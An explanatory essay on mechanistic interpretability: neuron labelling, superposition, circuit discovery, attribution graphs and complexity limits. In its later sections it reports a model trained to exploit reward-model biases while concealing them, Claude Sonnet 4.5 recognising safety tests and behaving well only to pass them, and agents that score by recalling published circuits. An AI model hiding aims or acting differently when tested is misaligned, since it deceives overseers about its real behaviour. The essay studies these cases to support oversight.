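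The V shape has more support than a mere resemblance, which a clever person can find between almost any two pictures. It correctly predicts that the neuron will respond to objects that are neither cats nor cars, and the Hindustan Times adds that a Dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not make it fire. But in a revision on 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, so no one can tell from 4e:55 which of the two the network has seen.

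The second piece of evidence was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a circuit in which later neurons do recover a feature stored this way.

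Cammarata's best evidence is an experiment on the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons had been easy to interpret. He kept the network's size and training data the same but made design changes that other developers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Between 99% and 100% of the neurons in that layer then became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a large network had several. They were not full of the arbitrary mixtures he should have seen if networks overlap unrelated features when they have too few neurons. However, he judged the neurons himself, and people who had not spent years on this network might find them harder to interpret.

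Superposition may still occur elsewhere in InceptionV1. Its early layers contain neurons that detect curves at particular angles, but some angles are missing. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to these layers and found curve detectors that fill gaps in the set, as well as simpler features inside some polysemantic neurons. The autoencoder's penalty could have created some of these, but that is less likely because they fit the known set.

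### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition, which he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that detects one thing begins to respond to something related, and then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The finished neuron might look like an arbitrary mixture to someone who had not seen how each response led to the next.

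If superposition is the explanation, the things that share a neuron are unrelated and researchers would need a second model to separate them, whereas under recursive generalisation they share it for a reason that a person can discover. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron in a leading language model that fired on "pr", on some Base64 strings and on some Bengali. The decoded strings turned out to be "pr" words too.

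Cammarata also expects the work to get easier as it proceeds. As in a crossword, each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, and larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. He therefore thinks it may be easier to map a whole network than to look for one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts. He calls the strongest version of this claim highly speculative, and nobody has yet mapped a whole language model this way.

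### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

News reports often contrasted two of Cammarata's numbers. In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, his team could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. In 2026, he estimated that roughly 90% of the "neuron poles" in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

The earlier figure of 1.7% came from a strict test. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, showed GPT-4 passages with a neuron's activation at each token and asked it to explain what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then guessed the activations from the explanation alone. The score measured how well the guesses matched the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. The 1.7% is the share of neurons that scored at least 0.7 on a mixture of random passages and passages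 that make the neuron fire strongly. OpenAI's summary of the work, published under the same title, reports that just over 1,000 neurons reached 0.8, about a third of one percent.

A neuron that responds to only one thing can easily fail this test. Suppose a neuron's activations on eight words are 9, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the four words that make it fire are all about boats. Given the explanation "boats", GPT-4 might predict 5 for each of those four words and 0 for the rest. It would correctly identify which words make the neuron fire, but the correlation between the predicted and real activations would be only 0.52.

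The 2026 figures instead reflect judgements about whether the things that make a neuron fire belong together. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, and that he estimates about 70% have one main meaning. Sampling error could shift that figure by about four percentage points in either direction, and a different definition of "one meaning" could shift it much further.

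For Qwen3-32B he also changed the unit of analysis from the neuron to the pole, which is either the positive or the negative end of a neuron's activation range. A neuron in a recent language model computes two weighted sums, a gate *g* and a value *u*, and multiplies *u* by a function of *g* that is close to *g* when *g* is large and close to zero when *g* is well below zero. If *g* = 4, the activation is about 11.8 when *u* = 3 and −11.8 when *u* = −3. If *g* = −4, it is nearly zero for either value of *u*. A neuron whose positive pole detects boats and whose negative pole detects tax forms would count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, both would be clean in only 81% of neurons.

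| | 2023 | GPT-2 XL sample, 2026 | Qwen3-32B audit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Test | An explanation predicts activations with a score of at least 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job |
| Share passing | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The two GPT-2 XL figures at least describe the same network, so the difference between them must come from better tools and an easier test, though we don't know how much each contributed. As thezvi notes, nobody has made a like-for-like comparison.

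IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single meaning. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a stricter judge could count as separate meanings. He thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more, and he included a single number partly because early readers felt lost without one.

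### Testing the descriptions

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026. The team, which includes Cammarata, studied another Alibaba model, the mixture-of-experts Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each, then tested whether the descriptions were good enough to make predictions from.

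Given only a description of the neuron, another model could distinguish passages that make it fire from random text with 95% accuracy. But if the neuron rarely fires, most of the passages the model flags could be false positives. Suppose the neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the model is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. Among a thousand passages, the model would wrongly flag about fifty, and would probably also flag the one that does make the neuron fire.

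Another of their tests is closer to the one from 2023. They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with values simulated from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage. The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. That would be hard to do with a description that merely fitted a few examples, so this is strong evidence that the descriptions capture something real about when neurons fire strongly.

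Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Some were truly polysemantic, such as a neuron that is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Whether a neuron has one function can also depend on whether researchers look at what makes it fire or at what it adds to the running sum. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the token "John" more likely, but an automatic description based on the inputs did not mention the name. Shone and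 Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These results are a good reason to try neurons first, but they don't show that the superposition hypothesis is wrong in every case. The one-layer model from 2023 had features that no single neuron matched. And if a neuron also responds to a second, rare kind of input, that response is hard to find in any sample of ordinary text.

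### How much the labels explain

Reactions to the essay ranged from lukewarm to ecstatic. OpenAI staff were among its most enthusiastic readers, and one wrote that people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, so their praise was not entirely disinterested. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

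Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report. The first complaint is somewhat weaker now that the companion paper has appeared. The second rests on a distinction that Potts and others drew in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). For example, a description might say that a neuron responds to years from 2000 to 2003. One check is whether the neuron fires on those years and on nothing else. Another is to ask the model to complete "The year after 2001 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about another year, and see whether the answer changes to match. A neuron might pass the first check and fail the second, because the model could rely on other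 neurons for the answer. Potts and his co-authors applied both checks to the explanations from OpenAI's 2023 project and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

Jacob Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models can be consistent with Cammarata's 90%. A neuron in Qwen3-32B has 15,360 parameters, which determine what makes it fire, how strongly, and what it adds to the running sum. Someone who knows that the neuron is about the *Titanic* knows roughly when it will fire, but hardly any of this detail. Head Topics attributes a related objection to Nanda, that a full understanding also has to explain how neurons connect into circuits.

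The unexplained 2% to 4% is still between 66,000 and 131,000 poles, since Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore 3.3 million poles. Cammarata hopes the rest of the map will make these easier to work out. Until it does, someone trying to rule out a dangerous behaviour cannot assume that the unexplained poles are harmless.

Weak activations are another gap. Tigges and colleagues found that strong activations have most of the influence on later parts of the network. When they removed, for each token, the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised sub-networks, the loss rose by only 2.9%. But for a model with Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94, that rise would be about 0.056, roughly equal to Chinchilla's whole predicted advantage over Gopher.

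Other models seem to need more of their neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token. This is an unreviewed blog post by a little-known author, though the measurement is simple enough for others to repeat. If the result holds up, a larger model's neurons may be easier to label, but each token it writes may still need a much longer explanation.

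## Tracing how the parts act together

Someone who knows what makes each neuron fire still has to find out how neurons, attention heads and layers combine to produce an answer. Researchers look for circuits, sets of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. They usually choose a behaviour, interfere with parts of the network to see which ones the behaviour depends on, and then test whether those parts can produce it without the rest.

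In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the parts of GPT-2 small act together. GPT-2 small is an early language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. One of their prompts was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should be followed by "Mary". A short rule gives the right answer: list the names, cross out any that appears twice, and give the one that is left. Researchers call the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence.

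The team measured success by subtracting the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

### Switching heads off

The simplest ablation sets a part's output to zero, but this can disrupt the model beyond removing the part's information. Suppose a head normally outputs a number between 6 and 8, depending on which name it has found, and training has adjusted the later layers to work with values around 7. A zero removes the information about the name, but it also gives the later layers a value they never normally receive. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they replaced a head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names.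 In this example the head would output 7, which still indicates that there is a name but no longer which one.

Removing a head affects the answer directly, through what the head adds to the final running sum, and indirectly, through every later head that reads its output. To separate these effects, the team used a method they call path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but, along one chosen route, replaced the head's output with its output on a sentence with other names. If the lead still drops when the replacement goes only from the head straight to the final scores, the head contributes directly.

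They worked backwards from the answer and found three heads late in the network, which they named name movers, that attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. Four earlier heads change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". Those four depend on heads that detect, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before.

These earlier heads mainly pass on a location. When the researchers substituted outputs from sentences in which the first "John" stood in a different place, the lead fell nearly as much as when they disrupted the four heads themselves. When they changed the name but kept its place, the lead barely changed. This is a good experiment because it shows whether the heads pass on the name or its location, whereas switching them off would have shown only that they matter.

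The finished circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. It does not explain the neuron blocks. Removing any single block except the first did little harm, but removing every block after the first left the model unable to do the task.

### Testing whether the circuit is enough

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it, except the neuron blocks, with averages. The lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's lead.

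This is weaker support than it sounds, because a cruder circuit did even better. That circuit left out two groups of heads, including one that works against the right answer, and its lead was within 0.1 of the full model's. A researcher who judged circuits only by how well they reproduce the behaviour would have preferred the less complete explanation.

The team also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the right name by picking the one that has not been repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something, and the model then ranked "John", the wrong name, above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have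 thought of this trick without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the model handles the altered sentences.

### Two paths to the same answer

Switching off parts one at a time can miss parts that matter. Suppose a network has two paths, A and B, and each carries a 1 when it has found the right answer and a 0 when a researcher removes it. Two later neurons combine them as

output = *r*(A + B) − *r*(A + B − 1)

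where *r* turns negative totals into zero.

| Experiment | A + B | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A removed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B removed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing path A or path B alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the answer. Their effects don't add up, unlike those of two small loads on a steel bar. Someone who removed the paths one at a time would conclude that neither matters, while someone who started with both off and switched one on would conclude that it was responsible for everything. We could give each path half the credit, but that would not match the result of any experiment on A or B.

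A circuit containing only A would also pass the previous section's test with a perfect score. Wang and colleagues use a similar example to argue for a stricter test, which they call completeness. A circuit passes if it and the whole model still perform alike after the same parts are removed from both. A circuit containing only A would fail, because removing A leaves nothing in the circuit, while the model still answers correctly through B.

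Their own circuit did well when they removed random heads or whole groups of similar heads. But they could not try every subset, because 26 heads have about 67 million and each needs testing on many sentences. Instead, they chose heads one by one to make the circuit and the model differ as much as possible. This search found sets with differences as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. The cruder circuit did about equally badly in this search.

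Language models also have redundancy that is harder to spot, because a spare part may not do the job until another part fails. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. Of the eight strongest replacements, four had already behaved much like name movers, but one had been attending mainly to the first "John" and copying that. Observing the intact model would not have revealed that this head was a backup for copying "Mary". The team guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them, but they did not test this.

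This compensation is called self-repair. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda in which later parts of a model partly made up for the loss of attention heads, to a degree that varied between inputs. An ablation therefore measures a head's contribution minus whatever the rest of the network restores. If removing a head would by itself lower performance by 3 points but other heads restore 2, the measured loss is 1. On another prompt, the measured loss for the same head might be 2.

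Brains do something similar. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity on both sides of a motor area indicated which movement was coming. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Together, the results suggest that either side can maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other.

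The mouse experimenters had only two sides to consider. To see the full effect of copying in GPT-2 small, a researcher would have to remove the three name movers and their eight main replacements together. A computer can easily test all 10,296 pairs of the model's 144 heads, but there are about 9 × 10¹⁵ groups of eleven. That is too many to test, so the researcher needs a good idea of which group to try.

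### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing a single answer through features instead of whole heads. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a simpler stand-in for part of the model. It is a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the running sum and learns to reproduce what the neuron blocks add to it. A feature found at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer's neuron block and to those of all later ones. The output of the third neuron block, for example, is approximately

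*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃

where *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ are the strengths of the features at layers 1, 2 and 3, and each *D* is a table of trained numbers. The feature strengths at layer 3 come from multiplying the running sum there by another table and setting any result below a threshold to zero.

Ameisen and colleagues replace the neuron blocks with these features and call the result the replacement model. They built one with 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model. It chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest cases and those the original got wrong. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, they used 30 million features, about 235 of which were active at a typical position in the text. The features' reconstruction error was about 22%.

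To study a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections, called error nodes, that supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original model. The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

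An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, prompt token, error term and likely output. An edge represents one node's direct influence on another, equal to the first node's activation times a fixed weight. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 1.5. A "say a capital" feature contributes 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, and an error node contributes 0.3. The total is 2.6, so if the threshold is 1, "say Austin" has an activation of 2.6.

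The contributions add up because the researchers fixed the attention weights and replaced the neurons, but they do so only near this one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near a single point, and the approximation gets worse farther from that point.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers next prune the graph. They ignore whether each influence is positive or negative and scale the inputs to every node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the values along each path and add the results for all the paths. If "Dallas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "say Austin", that path has a strength of 0.3. A direct edge of 0.1 from "Dallas" to "say Austin" would raise the total influence of "Dallas" to 0.4. Discarding the nodes with the least influence on the output typically removes nine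 tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and researchers sort related features into groups by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". Claude might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or just learnt to associate Dallas with Austin.

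In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the name of a capital more likely. Both routes lead to features that raise the probability of "Austin".

The researchers then tested this on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and Claude named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made Claude give answers that were not capitals.

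In their most convincing test, the researchers swapped one state's features for another's. They found the features for California by using the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude output "Sacramento". Damaging almost any important part can produce a wrong answer, but it is much harder to explain why this change produced the capital of California unless the answer depends on a representation of the state.

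The graph also contains direct edges from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. This is another case of parallel paths, with Claude using both the two-step route and a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes active on almost every prompt they examined.

These experiments are fairly rough. The researchers usually change whole groups of features at once, and they suppress a group by pushing its activity below zero instead of setting it to zero. They also usually try the change at several layers and report the one with the largest effect. In a broader check on single features, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Predictions were reasonably good for the next few layers and much worse for later layers.

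### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from the successes. Even in those cases, they found only a small part of what the model was doing. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

The most serious omission is attention. Because the researchers fix the attention weights, the graph can trace information that moved from one word to another but cannot show why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that Claude says "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not how the second "Aunt" directed attention to the word that had followed the first. Similarly, when Claude correctly answered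 "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a feature active on option B but did not show how Claude recognised 1945 as the right year.

In GPT-2 small, the main question was why the name mover heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". An attribution graph would not have answered it, but the older method of patching heads could.

Error nodes can also hide the important step. When a prompt asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

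The graphs also normally show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default unless a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why Claude makes up an answer about a barely familiar person, a researcher has to know why those features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but a researcher has to think of the right comparison first.

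The replacement model can be easier to read because it leaves out some steps of the original model's computation. Given the puzzle "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. This simplification is convenient if the original model only repeats the same information from layer to layer. But Copenhagen and Denmark features may also strengthen each other over several layers, and the shorter graph would not show this.

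### Larger models, longer answers and automated analysis

Claude 3.5 Haiku was already in commercial use, so the size of the model was not the main obstacle. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), released two months later, let outside researchers make attribution graphs for several openly available models. Findings from one model may partly carry over to others. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm behind a task stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, even when different components carried it out. Wang and colleagues had found less encouraging evidence in GPT-2 medium, the next size up from the model they mainly studied. A small number of heads again affected the answer directly, but some of them attended to neither name.

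Many researchers still work on the original small case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses GPT-2 small and the same task about names, partly so that its results can be compared with those of the earlier circuit studies.

Long answers are a bigger difficulty. Each token has its own graph, so a five-hundred-word reply would need more than five hundred graphs. Studying them at three hours each would take a person at least 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. Reasoning models often write thousands of words before they answer. Anthropic accepts that the method would need improvement, and perhaps help from AI, to handle text that long.

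A well-chosen graph can sometimes explain more than one word. Claude wrote a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such features in only about half the poems they studied, either because Claude does not always plan ahead or because their tools missed the plan.

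AI agents can now do some of the experiments, as they did for single neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the 2026 companion to Cammarata's essay. It is harder to tell whether an agent has discovered a circuit or recalled it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a GPT-5 answer that describes the circuit in GPT-2 small by citing the heads reported in published work. The description is mostly right, but it credits Anthropic with the discovery, which Redwood Research led. It also says the four middle heads directly suppress the score for "John", when they mainly redirect the name movers' attention. An agent could therefore score well on "rediscovering" a well-known circuit without running any experiments.

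### Networks with a known mechanism

One remedy is to test the methods on a network whose mechanism is known because someone designed it. An example is GPT-6 Astra's hand-written Breakout network, which two language models translated into programs. But this network may be far easier to analyse than a trained one.

A more realistic test is to train a large model to have a hidden aim and see whether researchers can find it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude that Marks and others had trained in this way. Its training texts claimed that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, were biased towards, for example, recipes with chocolate and poems followed by an extra verse about the poem. The model tended to satisfy such biases, including some it had never practised, and had learnt not to mention them.

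Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested. When they gave the model the same questions without the conversation format, the feature was active in only one. When they suppressed this feature and several related ones, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, the share of the model's continuations that suggested calling the emergency services if one sees a crime fell from 42% to 6%, and the share that urged the user to vote fell from 56% to 0%.

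The researchers knew about the hidden aim before they started, so this was not a blind test. Marks and the others had also trained the model to show a behaviour without specifying the circuit that would produce it. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, the strongest influences came from ordinary cooking features, because training had apparently created a more direct route from recipes to chocolate. The bias features still mattered, since suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". But even the people who trained the model could not have known in advance how much each route would contribute, so there was no known circuit to check the graph against.

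### How complete an explanation needs to be

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand all the pieces of neural networks. Researchers disagree about whether that is still a sensible goal. Barez and colleagues call the two main positions ambitious interpretability, where researchers seek a complete account of the mechanism, and pragmatic interpretability, where they judge success by a practical task.

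Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a pragmatic approach in 2025. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had once hoped for a full account, but he now thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which the team explains the change, more cautiously says that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach. It adds that more time and investment might change this, and it does not call for everyone to stop trying.

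The team's work on sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. In 2024 the team spent much of its time reducing the autoencoders' reconstruction error, but it did not know how small the error had to be before the features became useful. It learned more by trying the autoencoders on particular tasks. For example, the researchers had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. They concluded that researchers can easily fool themselves if they don't test their methods on tasks where the methods could fail.

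*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) takes its main example of a useful partial method from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of bad behaviour in safety tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers found a pattern of activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%. In the paper, Nanda argues that this simple technique worked better than more complicated ones.

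Learning that 0% was misleading did not require a map of Claude. But 8% may still be too low, since subtracting the pattern only partly solved the problem, and the model might have had other ways of recognising a test. The same difficulty arises with the two paths, where the result of removing one depends on whether the other remains. A fuller account of how Claude recognises tests would help to settle whether 8% is too low.

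*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that understanding a model's mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. It also argues that the ambitious programme is still viable, citing steady progress towards simpler circuits that match a model's behaviour more rigorously. One approach is to train networks in which most of the weights are zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace. This would make new networks easier to explain, but it would not explain the ones already in use.

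Others object to choosing research by its expected usefulness. A commenter on DeepMind's essay argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have given up if they had demanded results within ten years. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, grants that practical tasks are appealing but argues that it is a mistake to judge interpretability by whether it improves a chosen measure.

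The best choice depends on what people need to know. Interpretability research of this kind suits practical tasks, where a wrong explanation leads to a visible failure. It is less useful for ruling out a rare disaster, because a wrong explanation may pass every test until the disaster happens. Ruling one out requires a more complete account, as ambitious researchers argue, but so far they have produced such accounts only for very small networks or narrow tasks. The best-known of these accounts, which describes a circuit in GPT-2 small, failed its own hardest test of completeness.

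## What has been proved about the cost and uniqueness of explanations

Wang and colleagues did not test every subset of the 26 attention heads in their GPT-2 small circuit, because there are 67 million subsets. Theorists have proved results that bear on whether a better method could avoid most of that work, and on whether a network has a single correct explanation.

### Impossible questions and expensive ones

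Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that if a question about what a program computes has different answers for different programs, no algorithm can answer it for every program. The difficulty is that a program can run forever, and someone who has waited a week for an output cannot tell whether it will ever arrive.

A single pass through a trained network always finishes, because it consists of a fixed number of simple calculations. If the number of possible inputs is also finite, a computer could in principle try them all, so Rice's theorem does not apply. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any 100-token prompt makes an insult the model's most likely next word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts, far too many to try in practice, but the question is decidable, meaning that a definite procedure would eventually answer it. Rice's theorem becomes relevant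 if a model can generate text indefinitely and store intermediate results in unlimited memory, but any fixed limit on the running time makes the question decidable again.

The practical obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge family of puzzles, such as timetabling, whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. A method is fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method, but nobody has proved it.

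Solving *K u* = *f* for a bridge with *n* unknown movements takes at most about *n*³ steps, so doubling *n* multiplies the number of steps by eight. Trying every subset of *n* neurons takes 2ⁿ steps, so adding just one neuron doubles the number of steps.

### Finding the smallest circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard it is to compute answers to many questions that researchers ask about circuits. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of neurons and serve as the neuron blocks in transformers.

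| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit below a given size that reproduces the output for one input | NP-hard |
| Find one that reproduces the output for every possible input | Harder still, as far as anyone knows |
| Count the circuits below a given size that reproduce an output | NP-hard or worse |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes an output | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that every working circuit draws on | NP-hard |
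| Check that no removal from a chosen group of neurons changes an output | Fast if the group is small |
| Find neurons that fire for one set of inputs and not for another | Fast |
| Find a working circuit and one neuron it cannot do without | Fast |

The second task is harder than the first because even checking a proposed circuit means comparing it with the network on every possible input. Finding a circuit that is nearly the smallest is also hard. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as is widely believed, then no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to the smallest in percentage terms. The same limits apply to methods that use randomness or may fail in a small number of cases, and they hold even for shallow networks.

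Much of the work on single neurons takes little computation. To find a neuron that fires for boats and not for tax forms, a researcher only has to run the network on examples of both and look at the activations. Studying how neurons work together takes more computation.

The last task in the table can be solved by binary search. If the neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, some single removal must break the output, because the whole network gives the right output and the empty one does not. The search starts by removing the first half of the neurons and testing the output. If the output is still right, the search continues among the remaining neurons, and otherwise it continues within the first half. For a million neurons, twenty tests are enough. The result is a working circuit and one neuron it needs, but any number of its other neurons may be unnecessary.

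Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automatic methods, which remove components one at a time when doing so hardly changes the behaviour, mostly find circuits of this weaker kind. That would explain why their circuits often contain unnecessary parts and vary with the researcher's settings.

All these theorems are about worst cases. No fast method can work on every network, but the networks on which a method fails might be ones designed to be difficult. Trained networks could have some regularity that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, although they think the evidence so far is against it, and they do not want their results to discourage anyone from trying. They also prove that a computer can translate the question about one input into a standard logic problem, which existing software handles reasonably well in many practical cases. No such translation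 is available for the question about every input.

Researchers may not need the smallest circuit, just as a mechanic can use a wiring diagram that shows a few irrelevant wires. But if they need a guarantee that nothing smaller would work, using an AI system for the search will not get around the theorem, because it applies to any algorithm.

### Ruling out an output

A safety inspector is more likely to ask whether any permitted input can produce a forbidden output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that answering this question is NP-hard even for a network with one layer. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves the same for networks whose neurons all turn negative totals into zero, and concludes that practical networks easily meet the conditions for hardness.

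Such networks can be hard to check because they can encode logic puzzles. Suppose a puzzle has three switches, *x*, *y* and *z*, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and one of its conditions is that *x* is on, *y* is on or *z* is off. If *r* replaces negative numbers with zero, the neuron *r*(*z* − *x* − *y*) outputs 1 when the switches break this condition and 0 otherwise. A network with one such neuron per condition can count the broken conditions. If a few extra neurons rule out switches set halfway, checking whether the network's output can be zero is the same as checking whether the puzzle has a solution.

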